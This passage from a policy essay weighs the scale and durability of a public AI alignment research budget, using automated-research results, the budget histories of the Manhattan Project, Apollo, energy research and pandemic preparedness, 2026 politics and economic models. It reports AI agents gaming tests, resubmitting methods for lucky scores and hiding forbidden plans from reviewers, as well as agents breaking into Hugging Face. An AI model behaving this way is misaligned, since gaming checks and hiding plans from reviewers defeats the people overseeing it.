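A model that improved from 60% to 90% would have closed 75% of the gap. Each fault had three to five tests. The agents had to raise the geometric mean across them, so a method that did nothing on one test scored zero overall. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

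The agents improved the models on all ten faults. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For every fault, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

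The comparison favored the agents. The humans submitted one idea each time and never saw how it performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and learned from every result. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the winning score. On deception, Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for the human proposals, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and interpret the result as support for a division of labor in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

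Agents were still much cheaper to run than human researchers, at about $4 an hour compared with $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours. The $4 excludes the cost of the chips used for training and of the people who built the system and checked the tests.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on the same automated audit that produced these figures, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

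### What people would still have to check

The agents succeeded on faults that people had already defined and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research whose quality is hard to judge. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. The blog version has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which omits the limit to "well-characterized" faults.

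The agents also relied heavily on existing human research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, in which the model learns from its own better answers. In a single test run, removing the literature survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. If research on new problems slowed, the agents might have less to build on.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how larger projects could go wrong even if no AI system tried to sabotage them. Alignment research includes many judgments that are hard to check. Automated researchers could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and a company might then release a model, wrongly believing it was safe.

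Some of the agents also cheated. The monitors caught 39 cases among 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In others, an agent imitated the format of a test or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result, but the agents often wrote down their intentions where the monitors could read them, which more capable agents might not do.

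Better tests would help, but tests can still miss serious problems. In its assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. An automated researcher working to pass those checks could have scored well without fixing the problem.

A simple calculation shows how much the need for human checking matters. If AI systems did their part of the work instantly and for free, the limit would be:

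> greatest possible increase in output = 1 ÷ share of the work that people must still do

If people still had to do half the work, 620 researchers could do the work of 1,240 at most. If people had to do a fifth, the figure would be 3,100. The 620 could match 10,000 researchers only if people did no more than about 6% of the work. That may be possible for faults with good tests, where a person has to examine only the few best methods. It is much less likely for research where someone has to read every argument and decide whether it is right.

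Computing power would become a larger part of the cost. In the study, 150 30-minute attempts used 75 hours of training time on one chip. Chen and colleagues expect some harder faults to show up only when models work on tasks for days. If each attempt took three days on the same chip, all 150 would take about 15 months, so a program would need many chips running at once.

A public program could therefore plan for fewer than 10,000 researchers if it bought enough computing power, but it would need more of them to be good at designing tests and finding mistakes. Those skills take experience, and if AI systems took over the routine experiments on which newcomers now learn, the program would have to find another way to train them.

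## What happened to mission budgets after the crisis passed

The Congressional Research Service noted in its 2009 comparison that funding for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research rose rapidly and then fell rapidly. Spending on pandemic preparedness followed the same course after COVID-19. Of the four, only the atomic bomb program later grew larger than it had been during its crisis.

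The table's last row uses the regular budget of BARDA, the office in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that pays companies to develop vaccines and other medical defenses.

| Program | During the crisis | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs (dollars of the time) | $0.55 billion a year on average, August 1942 to December 1945 | $0.3 billion in 1946, roughly $0.5 billion a year in the late 1940s, about $1.8 billion in fiscal 1953 |
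| Apollo (dollars of the time) | $3.4 billion in fiscal 1967 | $2.5 billion in 1969, $0.2 billion in 1973, nothing in 1974 |
| Energy research (2016 dollars) | $8.6 billion in fiscal 1979 | About $2.0 billion a year in the late 1990s, $4.5 billion in 2018 |
| Pandemic preparedness (dollars of the time) | $20 billion or more committed by Operation Warp Speed in about a year | BARDA's budget was about $0.7 billion in fiscal 2022 and $1.0 billion in 2024 |

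### The bomb program's slump and recovery

The Army began shrinking the Manhattan Project within weeks of Japan's surrender. In September 1945 it closed the S-50 plant at Oak Ridge and shut down part of Y-12. The graphite in Hanford's oldest reactor was swelling, so the Army turned the reactor off in March 1946 to keep it in reserve. When Y-12 stopped enriching uranium at the end of that year, its workforce fell from 8,600 to 1,500. Oppenheimer and many other senior scientists left Los Alamos.

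The project struggled partly because nobody knew who would own it. Congress argued until August 1946 over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, and the new Atomic Energy Commission didn't take over until January 1, 1947. According to a later government count, the country had nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, and none was ready to use at short notice.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Five months later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, and in June 1950 the Korean War began. By fiscal 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission was spending nearly as much in one year as the whole Manhattan Project had spent by the end of 1945, though prices had risen by about half. The program continues today under the National Nuclear Security Administration, which has a budget of more than $20 billion a year.

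The Atomic Energy Commission was set up before it had a large budget. For more than two and a half years before the first Soviet atomic test, it kept the laboratories and plants running on moderate funding, so they could expand quickly once the government wanted more bombs.

The Atomic Energy Commission inherited all of the Manhattan Project's research and development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018), and also put much of its effort into civilian nuclear power. From 1948 to 1977 the government spent $51.6 billion (in 2016 dollars) on nuclear energy research, three times what it spent on coal, oil and gas research.

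### Apollo was never very popular

Congress started cutting NASA's budget years before Apollo landed on the Moon. By fiscal 1968 the Vietnam War was costing more than $20 billion a year, over six times as much as Apollo, and President Johnson also wanted money for his antipoverty programs. In 1967, the year of the Apollo 1 fire and of riots in Newark and Detroit, Congress cut about half a billion dollars from NASA's $5.1 billion request, and Johnson accepted the cut.

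Public opinion gave Congress little reason not to cut NASA's budget. In a 2003 study of polls, the space historian Roger Launius found that 45% to 60% of Americans throughout the 1960s thought the government was spending too much on space. A majority said Apollo was worth the cost in only one poll, taken around the first Moon landing in July 1969. In the summer of 1965, a third of the public wanted to cut the space budget and 16% wanted to raise it. Three and a half years later, those figures were 40% and 14%.

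Launius concludes that Apollo went ahead for Cold War reasons while the public mostly went along with it. So a government can start a mission without much popular support. But once the United States had won the race, few voters would have punished a politician for ending the program.

NASA stopped ordering Saturn V rockets in August 1968, 11 months before the first Moon landing. It canceled one Apollo flight in January 1970 and two more that September. The last two cancellations saved only about $40 million, because contractors had already built most of the hardware. In its 1973 budget proposal, quoted by The Planetary Society, NASA wrote that Apollo had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required".

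NASA survived and moved on to the space shuttle, which President Nixon approved in January 1972. But its share of federal spending fell from 4.4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975.

### Energy research followed the oil price, at first

Before the 1973 oil embargo, the government's energy research was mostly nuclear. In response to the embargo, the government added modest funding for renewable energy and efficiency, which received $1.7 billion and $413 million respectively from fiscal 1973 to 1977, in 2016 dollars. Total energy research funding then rose steeply to its peak in 1979, the year of the Iranian Revolution and the second oil crisis. By the late 1990s, it had fallen by more than three-quarters.

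The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had the best protection against annual budget politics. Congress created it in 1980 with about $20 billion in initial funding and a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Congress took back several billion dollars of unspent money in 1984 and most of the rest at the end of 1985, and the corporation closed in 1986. The Congressional Research Service attributes the closure to lower energy prices, environmental problems, lack of support from the Reagan administration, and administrative difficulties.

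When oil prices rose again from 2004 to 2008, energy research didn't get a comparable increase in funding. The next jump came from the 2009 stimulus law, a response to the recession, which produced a one-year spike of $13 billion in 2016 dollars, more than the 1979 peak. Funding then fell back, and in 2018 it was about half its 1979 level.

### Pandemic preparedness and the plan for $65 billion

In September 2021 the White House published a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, treatments, tests and early warning of new diseases. The plan was modeled on Apollo, with a central "mission control" to run the work. Spread evenly, the spending would have been $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year.

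The administration asked for $15 billion to start. The House passed a bill that November with about $10 billion for public health and pandemic preparedness, but the Senate never passed it. In March 2022, weeks after the Omicron wave had killed Americans at one of the highest rates of the pandemic, congressional leaders dropped $15.6 billion of COVID-19 funding from a spending bill because they couldn't agree on how to pay for it. The president then requested $88 billion over five years for preparedness, which Congress also didn't provide.

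Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022. Six months later, as part of a deal on the debt limit, it took back about $27 billion of unspent COVID-19 money.

BARDA's regular budget rose by about 80% between 2020 and 2024, but even the 2024 budget was less than a sixth of what the White House had wanted each year.

The government later canceled some of the work it did fund. After bird flu spread among American dairy cattle in 2024, HHS gave Moderna contracts worth more than $700 million to develop vaccines against pandemic flu. A new administration canceled them in May 2025. In August Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Many scientists disputed his argument that the vaccines didn't protect well against respiratory infections. The government had spent billions on mRNA vaccines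 four years earlier.

### Five explanations for why some budgets last

People who want a durable AI safety program could try to copy whatever protected the nuclear weapons budget. Five explanations are plausible, and the four histories allow a rough test of each:

| Factor | Nuclear weapons | Apollo | Energy research | Pandemic preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A continuing rival | Yes | Until 1969 | No | No |
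| A standing agency | From 1947 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A military customer | Yes | No | No | Barely |
| Spending in many districts | Somewhat | Yes | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Money committed for years ahead | Mostly no | No | For synthetic fuels | Planned, not funded |
| Result | Slump, then growth | Ended | Large fall, partial recovery | Large fall, small lasting increase |

The explanation that budgets last when there is *a continuing rival* fits the cases well. The Soviet Union kept building bombs, but it had lost the race to the Moon by the time Congress finished cutting Apollo. The virus complicates this explanation, because it was still killing people when Congress stopped paying. A persistent danger may hold politicians' attention only if it comes from a person, or at least a government. The end of the Soviet Union also tests the explanation within one case. Spending on nuclear weapons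 fell sharply in the early 1990s, but recovered as the laboratories took on the job of keeping old warheads reliable without testing them.

Permanent status seems to protect an agency more than its mission. NASA outlived Apollo, and BARDA outlived the $65 billion pandemic preparedness plan. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which had no mission beyond synthetic fuels, disappeared.

*A military customer* could also explain why funding lasted, but only the weapons program clearly had one. Since that program also had a lasting rival, these histories can't show which of the two mattered more. DARPA is weak evidence for the customer, since it serves the military and its budget stayed steady long after the Soviet Union collapsed. But people study DARPA partly because it has lasted, so it isn't an unbiased case.

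The evidence is weakest for the idea that spending in many districts protects a program's budget. Apollo gave work to more than 500 contractors across the country and still lost its funding, while the nuclear weapons program kept its funding despite relying heavily on a few large sites. Local jobs may explain why NASA kept its centers open, but they didn't prevent the end of the Moon flights.

Committing money years ahead failed to protect the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, the one large program funded that way, because Congress could take back whatever hadn't been spent. The canceled vaccine contracts show that even a signed agreement gives limited protection. Paying for a whole research project at the start would be safer, but the government could no longer stop a weak one.

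Four cases can't settle much. Suppose each of the five factors were a coin toss with no connection to funding, and each history either lasted or didn't. The chance that a given factor would match all four results is 1 in 16, so:

> chance that at least one of five factors matches perfectly = 1 − (15/16)⁵ ≈ 28%

A perfect match could therefore easily be luck. The cases also aren't independent, since the Energy Department grew partly out of the Atomic Energy Commission and all four come from one country.

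The factors tentatively favor AI security over alignment research. Security has China as a rival, the Pentagon as a customer, and established agencies that already do related work. Alignment research has only CAISI, a small agency.

### The hack, the election and the polls

Two events raised AI's political importance in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours and wants much stricter rules on AI, thinks the break-in did more to build support in Congress than anything except Coxon's resignation.

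The Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters sided against the industry on 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a tally in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, though some counts weren't final.

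It is easy to read too much into the 56% because the question combined AI with data centers. Many people oppose data centers because of electricity bills or the local environment, and an alignment program would help with neither. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers weren't voters' most important issue. Respondents to a Marquette poll in Wisconsin ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

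Surveys about AI itself show broad worry. In October, AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported that 64% of Americans held that view, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025. Among Republicans, 61% wanted more.

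These questions measured support for rules, which cost the government little, whereas Launius's polls covered spending, where support for Apollo was weakest. Someone who wants tougher regulation of AI companies may still object to spending $5 billion of public money on research that helps those companies fix their own products.

### The president and the arithmetic of a veto

President Trump opposes slowing AI down and has relied on voluntary measures. His executive order of June 2 asks developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order states it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval. In September, he and leading AI companies signed an accord on what he called "tremendous self-policing".

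Under the accord, companies have promised to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They want an independent committee to hold its first meeting by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report on a White House meeting about the next steps. As of early November, the administration hadn't said how it would check their work.

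Congress could pass binding rules anyway, but the votes would be hard to get. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. Some AI-related bills can attract that many. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from data center costs, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill hasn't yet passed, and it deals with energy prices instead of dangerous models.

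The president's opposition to rules doesn't necessarily extend to spending, since his own budget request would more than double CAISI's funding.

### What Congress may fund through must-pass bills

A president finds it hard to veto the annual defense bill or the bills that keep the government open. Wiblin thinks the most obvious AI measure to attach to one of them is proper funding for CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Steptoe reports that the Senate's defense spending bill for fiscal 2027 totals $1.072 trillion. Adding the $100 million a year that the latest House bill would authorize for CAISI would increase that total by about 0.01%.

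Lawmakers are trying to use the must-pass defense authorization bill to limit chip sales to China, and the leaders of both parties in the House support the idea. But that bill doesn't provide money, so CAISI would still need funding from an appropriations bill, which is also must-pass.

Congress could take a while to agree on full-year funding. Temporary funding for the government runs out on December 11, and in late November the two parties' spending plans were hundreds of billions of dollars apart. The Senate Democrats' lead negotiator wants another temporary law lasting into early 2027, when her party will have more leverage. Such laws usually bar agencies from starting new programs. Some Democrats also want to use the spending bill to end the war in Iran, and Congress will have to deal with the federal debt limit in 2027. Any war competes for money and attention, though Vietnam drained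 the budget more in Apollo's time than the war in Iran does now.

CAISI would also need to recover as an institution. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired and fired one director within days in April, and that the next one left after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Reporting to the White House might bring the center more money, but it would also tie its work more closely to a president who opposes binding rules.

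Cyberdefense is in a stronger position. Senate appropriators have proposed $2.68 billion for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in fiscal 2027, $77 million more than in 2026, although the president had asked for a deep cut. Little of the increase is specific to AI, but at least $5 million would go to AI-assisted security testing, half as much as CAISI's entire budget.

A bipartisan bill introduced on November 10, the American AI Security Act, would give AI testing something close to a military customer. Developers would have to let the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, review powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If it missed the deadline, the company could release the model, so Congress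 would have to fund enough reviewers for the law to work. The bill would create steady demand for tests of dangerous abilities, but much less for research on whether a model has hidden aims.

### Whether attention will fade or return

The earlier programs give good reason to expect attention to AI to fade. Congress lost interest in pandemic preparedness within two years of the worst public health emergency in a century. Voters still care more about prices and the economy than about AI. If 2027 passes without another alarming incident, the new members of Congress may focus on data centers and electricity bills.

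The opposing view is that AI differs from those crises because AI systems keep becoming more capable, whereas the Moon race ended when Apollo 11 landed and the oil crisis eased when prices fell. Wiblin expects further "warning shots", ranging from another hack to an attack that disables critical infrastructure. He thinks politicians could soon be 10 or 100 times more willing to act.

Funding for energy research peaked around the second oil crisis in six years, which suggests that repeated shocks can keep a budget growing. But the later rise in prices, from 2004 to 2008, did much less to increase funding. The pandemic is a stronger warning against counting on repeated shocks, since new waves of the same disease didn't persuade Congress to pay. AI incidents would probably have to get visibly worse to persuade it.

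Renewed attention to AI risk might not produce a research budget. Wiblin predicts that after a serious incident, the public would rally around a simple demand such as banning superintelligence. The legislators responding would, on average, know less about AI than those working on it now, and some voters might want to punish the companies. A ban would need inspectors and possibly verification technology for data centers, but it might leave alignment researchers with little new money or less access to the models they study.

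For this reason, Wiblin wants people to write good legislation before the next crisis, while they have time to think. Apollo is a useful precedent because NASA could answer Kennedy quickly in 1961 thanks to its early studies. A modest alignment program could prepare by training researchers, securing access to models and keeping costed plans ready for expansion. The program would still have useful work to do if the larger budget never came.

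## Whether a mission-scale budget would be large enough to matter

A public program with DARPA's budget would be about six times as large as all known government and philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2025. It would also equal 0.6% of what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta plan to put into capital expenditure in 2026. Whether such a budget is "large enough" depends on the comparison:

- *Present safety spending*: how much would the program enlarge the field?
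- *Frontier AI spending*: could safety researchers keep up with the companies building more capable models?
- *The cost of the work*: would the money pay for the researchers, computing power and secure buildings that the work needs?

A DARPA-sized budget looks large compared with current spending on AI safety, but tiny compared with what AI companies spend. It would pay the salaries of every alignment researcher who could be hired, but it would fund few experiments at the scale of the largest models.

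### Four budgets compared

The table divides each annual budget by $0.7 billion, the known safety spending of governments and philanthropies in 2025, and by $730 billion, the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026.

| Annual budget | Amount | Multiple of safety spending | Percentage of company capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, fiscal 2026 | $4.3 billion | 4.3 ÷ 0.7 = 6 times | 4.3 ÷ 730 = 0.6% |
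| Manhattan Project, average year | $6.6 billion | 6.6 ÷ 0.7 = 9 times | 6.6 ÷ 730 = 0.9% |
| Apollo, peak year | $42 billion | 42 ÷ 0.7 = 60 times | 42 ÷ 730 = 5.8% |
| 0.4% of present US GDP | $132 billion | 132 ÷ 0.7 = 189 times | 132 ÷ 730 = 18% |

The Manhattan figure spreads $33 billion, in 2025 dollars, over five fiscal years. The multiples are rough because the $0.7 billion for current safety spending is a rough estimate. Using the low estimate of $0.4 billion would make them about 75% higher. But if safety funders spend $1.9 billion in 2026, the total of their highest forecasts, DARPA's budget would be little more than twice their spending.

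A company's spending plans can change by more than DARPA's budget for ordinary reasons. In October, Microsoft cut its capex forecast by $5 billion because other firms delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter. That is more than Apollo cost in its peak year.

Even the largest budget in the table is one a government might request. The Pentagon's research, development and testing budget was $210 billion in fiscal 2026, and the administration asked for $344 billion for 2027, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The requested increase, $133 billion, is about 0.4% of GDP. Most of it depends on Congress approving money outside the regular annual spending bills.

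Much capex pays for serving customers, so it's an imperfect measure of research spending. Anthropic's October IPO filing allows a closer comparison. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, well below the pace implied by April's estimate of about $50 billion for the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. At that rate the year's total would be $11.9 billion, so DARPA's whole budget would cover a little over a third of one company's research computing. That fraction is probably falling, because Anthropic's spending on these uses was about five times what it had been a year earlier.

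### What a DARPA-sized budget would buy

A budget of $4.3 billion a year could, for example, provide $0.6 billion for researchers, $2.7 billion for computing and $1 billion for secure facilities. This example uses real unit costs.

| Item | Money | Unit cost | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | $0.6 billion | $300,000 a year each | 2,000 people |
| Computing | $2.7 billion | $3.1 billion a month for one frontier company's contract | 26 days |
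| Secure facilities | $1.0 billion | About $20 billion for a very large data center | A twentieth of one |

The salary is the lower end of what leading AI companies advertise and excludes shares, benefits and office costs. The computing price comes from Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes a figure from the filing of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity. The data center price is the average of Meta's two projects in Louisiana and Texas. That average is a poor guide to the cost of security, which would depend on the kind of attack the building had to withstand. A research facility could also be much smaller than Meta's.

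The program would run short of researchers before it ran short of money. Hiring 2,000 researchers would require more than tripling the field, which now has about 620 people. If the program hired only 620, it would have about $0.4 billion left over.

Experiments on the scale of frontier models would use up the computing money before the salary money. The remaining salary money would buy only four more days of the SpaceXAI contract, and the program's entire budget would buy six weeks. Belfield estimates that the computing money would pay for at most two training runs of the GPT-6 generation.

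An Apollo-sized budget of $42 billion would pay for the SpaceXAI contract for a year, with about $5 billion left over. At some level between DARPA's budget and Apollo's, a program would no longer have to choose its large experiments very carefully and could run a research effort on the scale of a leading company's.

Neither budget guarantees all the access to companies' models that alignment research needs. Companies sell the use of their released models, but some of this research needs the weights, versions saved during training, or unreleased models. A company can refuse to share these at any price, or stop sharing them after a bad result, unless a law or contract prevents it.

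Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects it to keep that promise. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will take the other steps to pace AI development only if the whole industry does. Embedded evaluators could give the public much better information, but scientists running long experiments of their own would need broader rights, including the right to publish.

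### Jones's model of how much to spend

None of these comparisons includes the value of reducing the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), estimates that value with the method US agencies use for safety rules. The agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000.

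In Jones's model, a typical person lives through a dangerous period and must divide income between consumption and safety. Spending more on safety means consuming less now, but it raises the chance of being alive afterwards:

> choose x to maximize u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here y is income, c is consumption and x is safety spending. The function u(c) is the well-being that consumption brings, δ(x) is the probability of extinction at that level of safety spending, V is the value of life after the dangerous period, and β makes future well-being count slightly less than present well-being. The best budget is the one where another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into his key equation:

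> s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of life. The share of income spent on safety is s. Effectiveness, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life, v, is about 180 years of consumption for an average American. With values Jones considers cautious, the ratio is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

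For more exact results, he assumes that some of the risk is impossible to remove and that the rest shrinks as spending adds up. His formula is equivalent to this one:

> remaining risk = unremovable risk + removable risk × (1 − ξ)^G

G is total safety spending, measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, ξ is 50%, and the dangerous period lasts ten years. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also changes one assumption at a time:

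| Assumption | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of it | 12.5% |
| Dangerous period of 5 years | 16.9% |
| Dangerous period of 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

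He then ran the model 10 million times with random values for the main assumptions. The average best budget was 8.1% of GDP, or about $2.7 trillion a year today. Spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in 65% of the runs, and the best budget was zero in 33%.

A second model gives a similarly large figure. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that even with a catastrophe risk of around 1%, people should be willing to give up at least 10% of their consumption every year to guarantee that AI goes well. This result measures the value of complete safety but doesn't establish whether any amount of spending could achieve it.

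### What if safety spending is less effective?

Jones's results depend heavily on ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. When ξ is 20%, he recommends spending 7.2% of GDP, which is more than 500 times DARPA's budget. When ξ is 10%, his formula gives zero.

There is no good evidence for any particular value. Researchers can measure whether a training method makes a model lie less often, but not how much that lowers the probability of human extinction. Jones therefore makes every value from 0 to 99% equally likely in his simulations. That is a fair way to show uncertainty, but it treats a nearly complete solution as being as likely as a useless one.

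The smooth curve is also doubtful. In the model, every extra dollar lowers the risk a little, and the first dollars lower it most. But years of basic alignment work might have no effect on the risk until somebody finds a method that companies can use. The model also assumes that the field can put trillions of dollars to use. At $300,000 each, 8.1% of GDP would pay for nine million researchers.

Diminishing returns probably set in sooner for AI security. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under broad assumptions, an organization should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on protection, and usually much less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this is because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. If a stolen model would do $100 billion of damage and the chance of theft is 5% a year, the expected loss is $5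 billion a year, and no one should spend more than $1.85 billion a year on preventing the theft. A government should include the damage to everyone in this calculation, although a company would probably count only its own.

The March 2025 draft of Jones's paper, the source of these figures, also seems to contain a mistake. Jones estimates that removing the entire 1% risk would be worth 1.2 years of GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost 1.58 years of GDP and remove only a third of the risk, so the cost would be about four times the benefit. The model appears to measure the value of life in single years of consumption but safety spending in ten-year blocks.

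With both measured in years, the best budget in the baseline case is zero, and the simpler estimate falls from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%. That is still $59 billion a year, more than Apollo's peak. The corrected model still supports very large budgets if the risk is higher. At a 5% risk, the lower of the two median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best budget is about 8% of GDP.

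A break-even calculation avoids having to guess ξ. If removing a 1% risk is worth 1.2 years of GDP, or about $40 trillion, then:

> break-even cut in risk = program cost ÷ $40 trillion × 1%

A DARPA-sized program would cost $43 billion over ten years. Its benefits would cover that cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.0011 percentage points, or about one chance in 90,000. Spending 0.4% of GDP for ten years would have to lower the probability by about one chance in 3,000 to break even. Nobody could check afterwards whether a program had achieved either reduction. Still, if the risk is around 1% and good research could remove even a small part of it, the case for a DARPA-sized budget is strong, and the case for spending trillions is much weaker.

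### Cheap experiments and expensive ones

The best argument that a modest budget could achieve a lot is that much safety research is cheap. In Chen and colleagues' study of automated researchers, each attempt to fix a fault took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. First-round grants from the Alignment Project averaged about $600,000. Giving that much to all 800 applicants would have cost $480 million, about a ninth of DARPA's budget.

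Cheap experiments can miss the most important problems. Small models may be unable to deceive their testers or plan over long periods, so a method that works on them may fail on a frontier model. Even the largest models Chen and colleagues used to check their methods were far smaller than frontier models.

Researchers could do most of the work on small models and save the expensive tests for the few methods that succeed. AI companies could run those tests, since they already have the models and the chips. This would make a DARPA-sized budget much more useful, but only if the companies agree to run the tests and report the failures. If they don't, the program would need either a law requiring them to or a budget closer to Apollo's.

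### Companies may cut their own safety work

Public money might replace some of what companies already do. A company that knows the government is paying for alignment research could move its own researchers to other projects. Economists call this crowding out, and the program's real contribution is what is left:

> net addition = public spending − cuts in company safety spending

Suppose companies devote 1% of their research and training computing to safety, which would come to $0.6 billion to $2.9 billion a year. Even if they cut all of that spending in response to a $4.3 billion public program, total safety spending would rise by $1.4 billion to $3.7 billion.

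The safety work could still get worse, because a company's own safety team has access to its models and data and some influence over releases. Losing ten people from that team might do more harm than adding twenty outside it would do good.

Crowding out is a bigger danger for AI security, where companies have commercial reasons to pay for protection. The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. If a government had offered to pay for the security, Anthropic would have had less reason to spend its own money. A subsidy should therefore cover only protection beyond what a company would buy anyway, such as defenses against a hostile state.

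A government could also require companies to maintain their own safety spending in return for grants or access to public facilities. Auditors would have trouble enforcing this, so it would be easier to require particular results, such as a set of tests before each release, and let the company decide how to pay for them. Public research can attract private money too, as the Alignment Project did when OpenAI contributed $7.5 million.

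### Research that also speeds up AI

Some safety research makes AI more capable. A method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a company can spend the time saved on building the next model. A large public AI safety program might therefore speed up the development of dangerous systems.

The program's size limits this danger somewhat, because its $2.7 billion of computing would equal only 1% to 5% of what companies put into research and training. But one good idea can contribute more than its share of the computing.

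In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that must divide its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. He tests how much a regulator would lose by fixing the safety share before knowing how well safety research works. The loss is small unless safety work also advances capabilities and so changes which plans are feasible for the regulator.

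A program could choose its projects partly by how much they would add to a model's abilities. Protecting model weights adds little, and testing for hidden aims adds little directly. Methods for training better-behaved models are more likely to do so, but they may be the methods companies are most willing to use. Refusing to fund them would be too cautious, since companies already have a commercial reason to develop the ones that improve their products.

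### Finishing too late

Even a large program can fail if it is too slow. DARPA's programs usually last three to five years, and Apollo took eight years to reach the Moon. In Gan's scenario, which uses numbers from the AI Futures Project, AI takes 18 months to go from automating computer programming to outperforming the best human experts.

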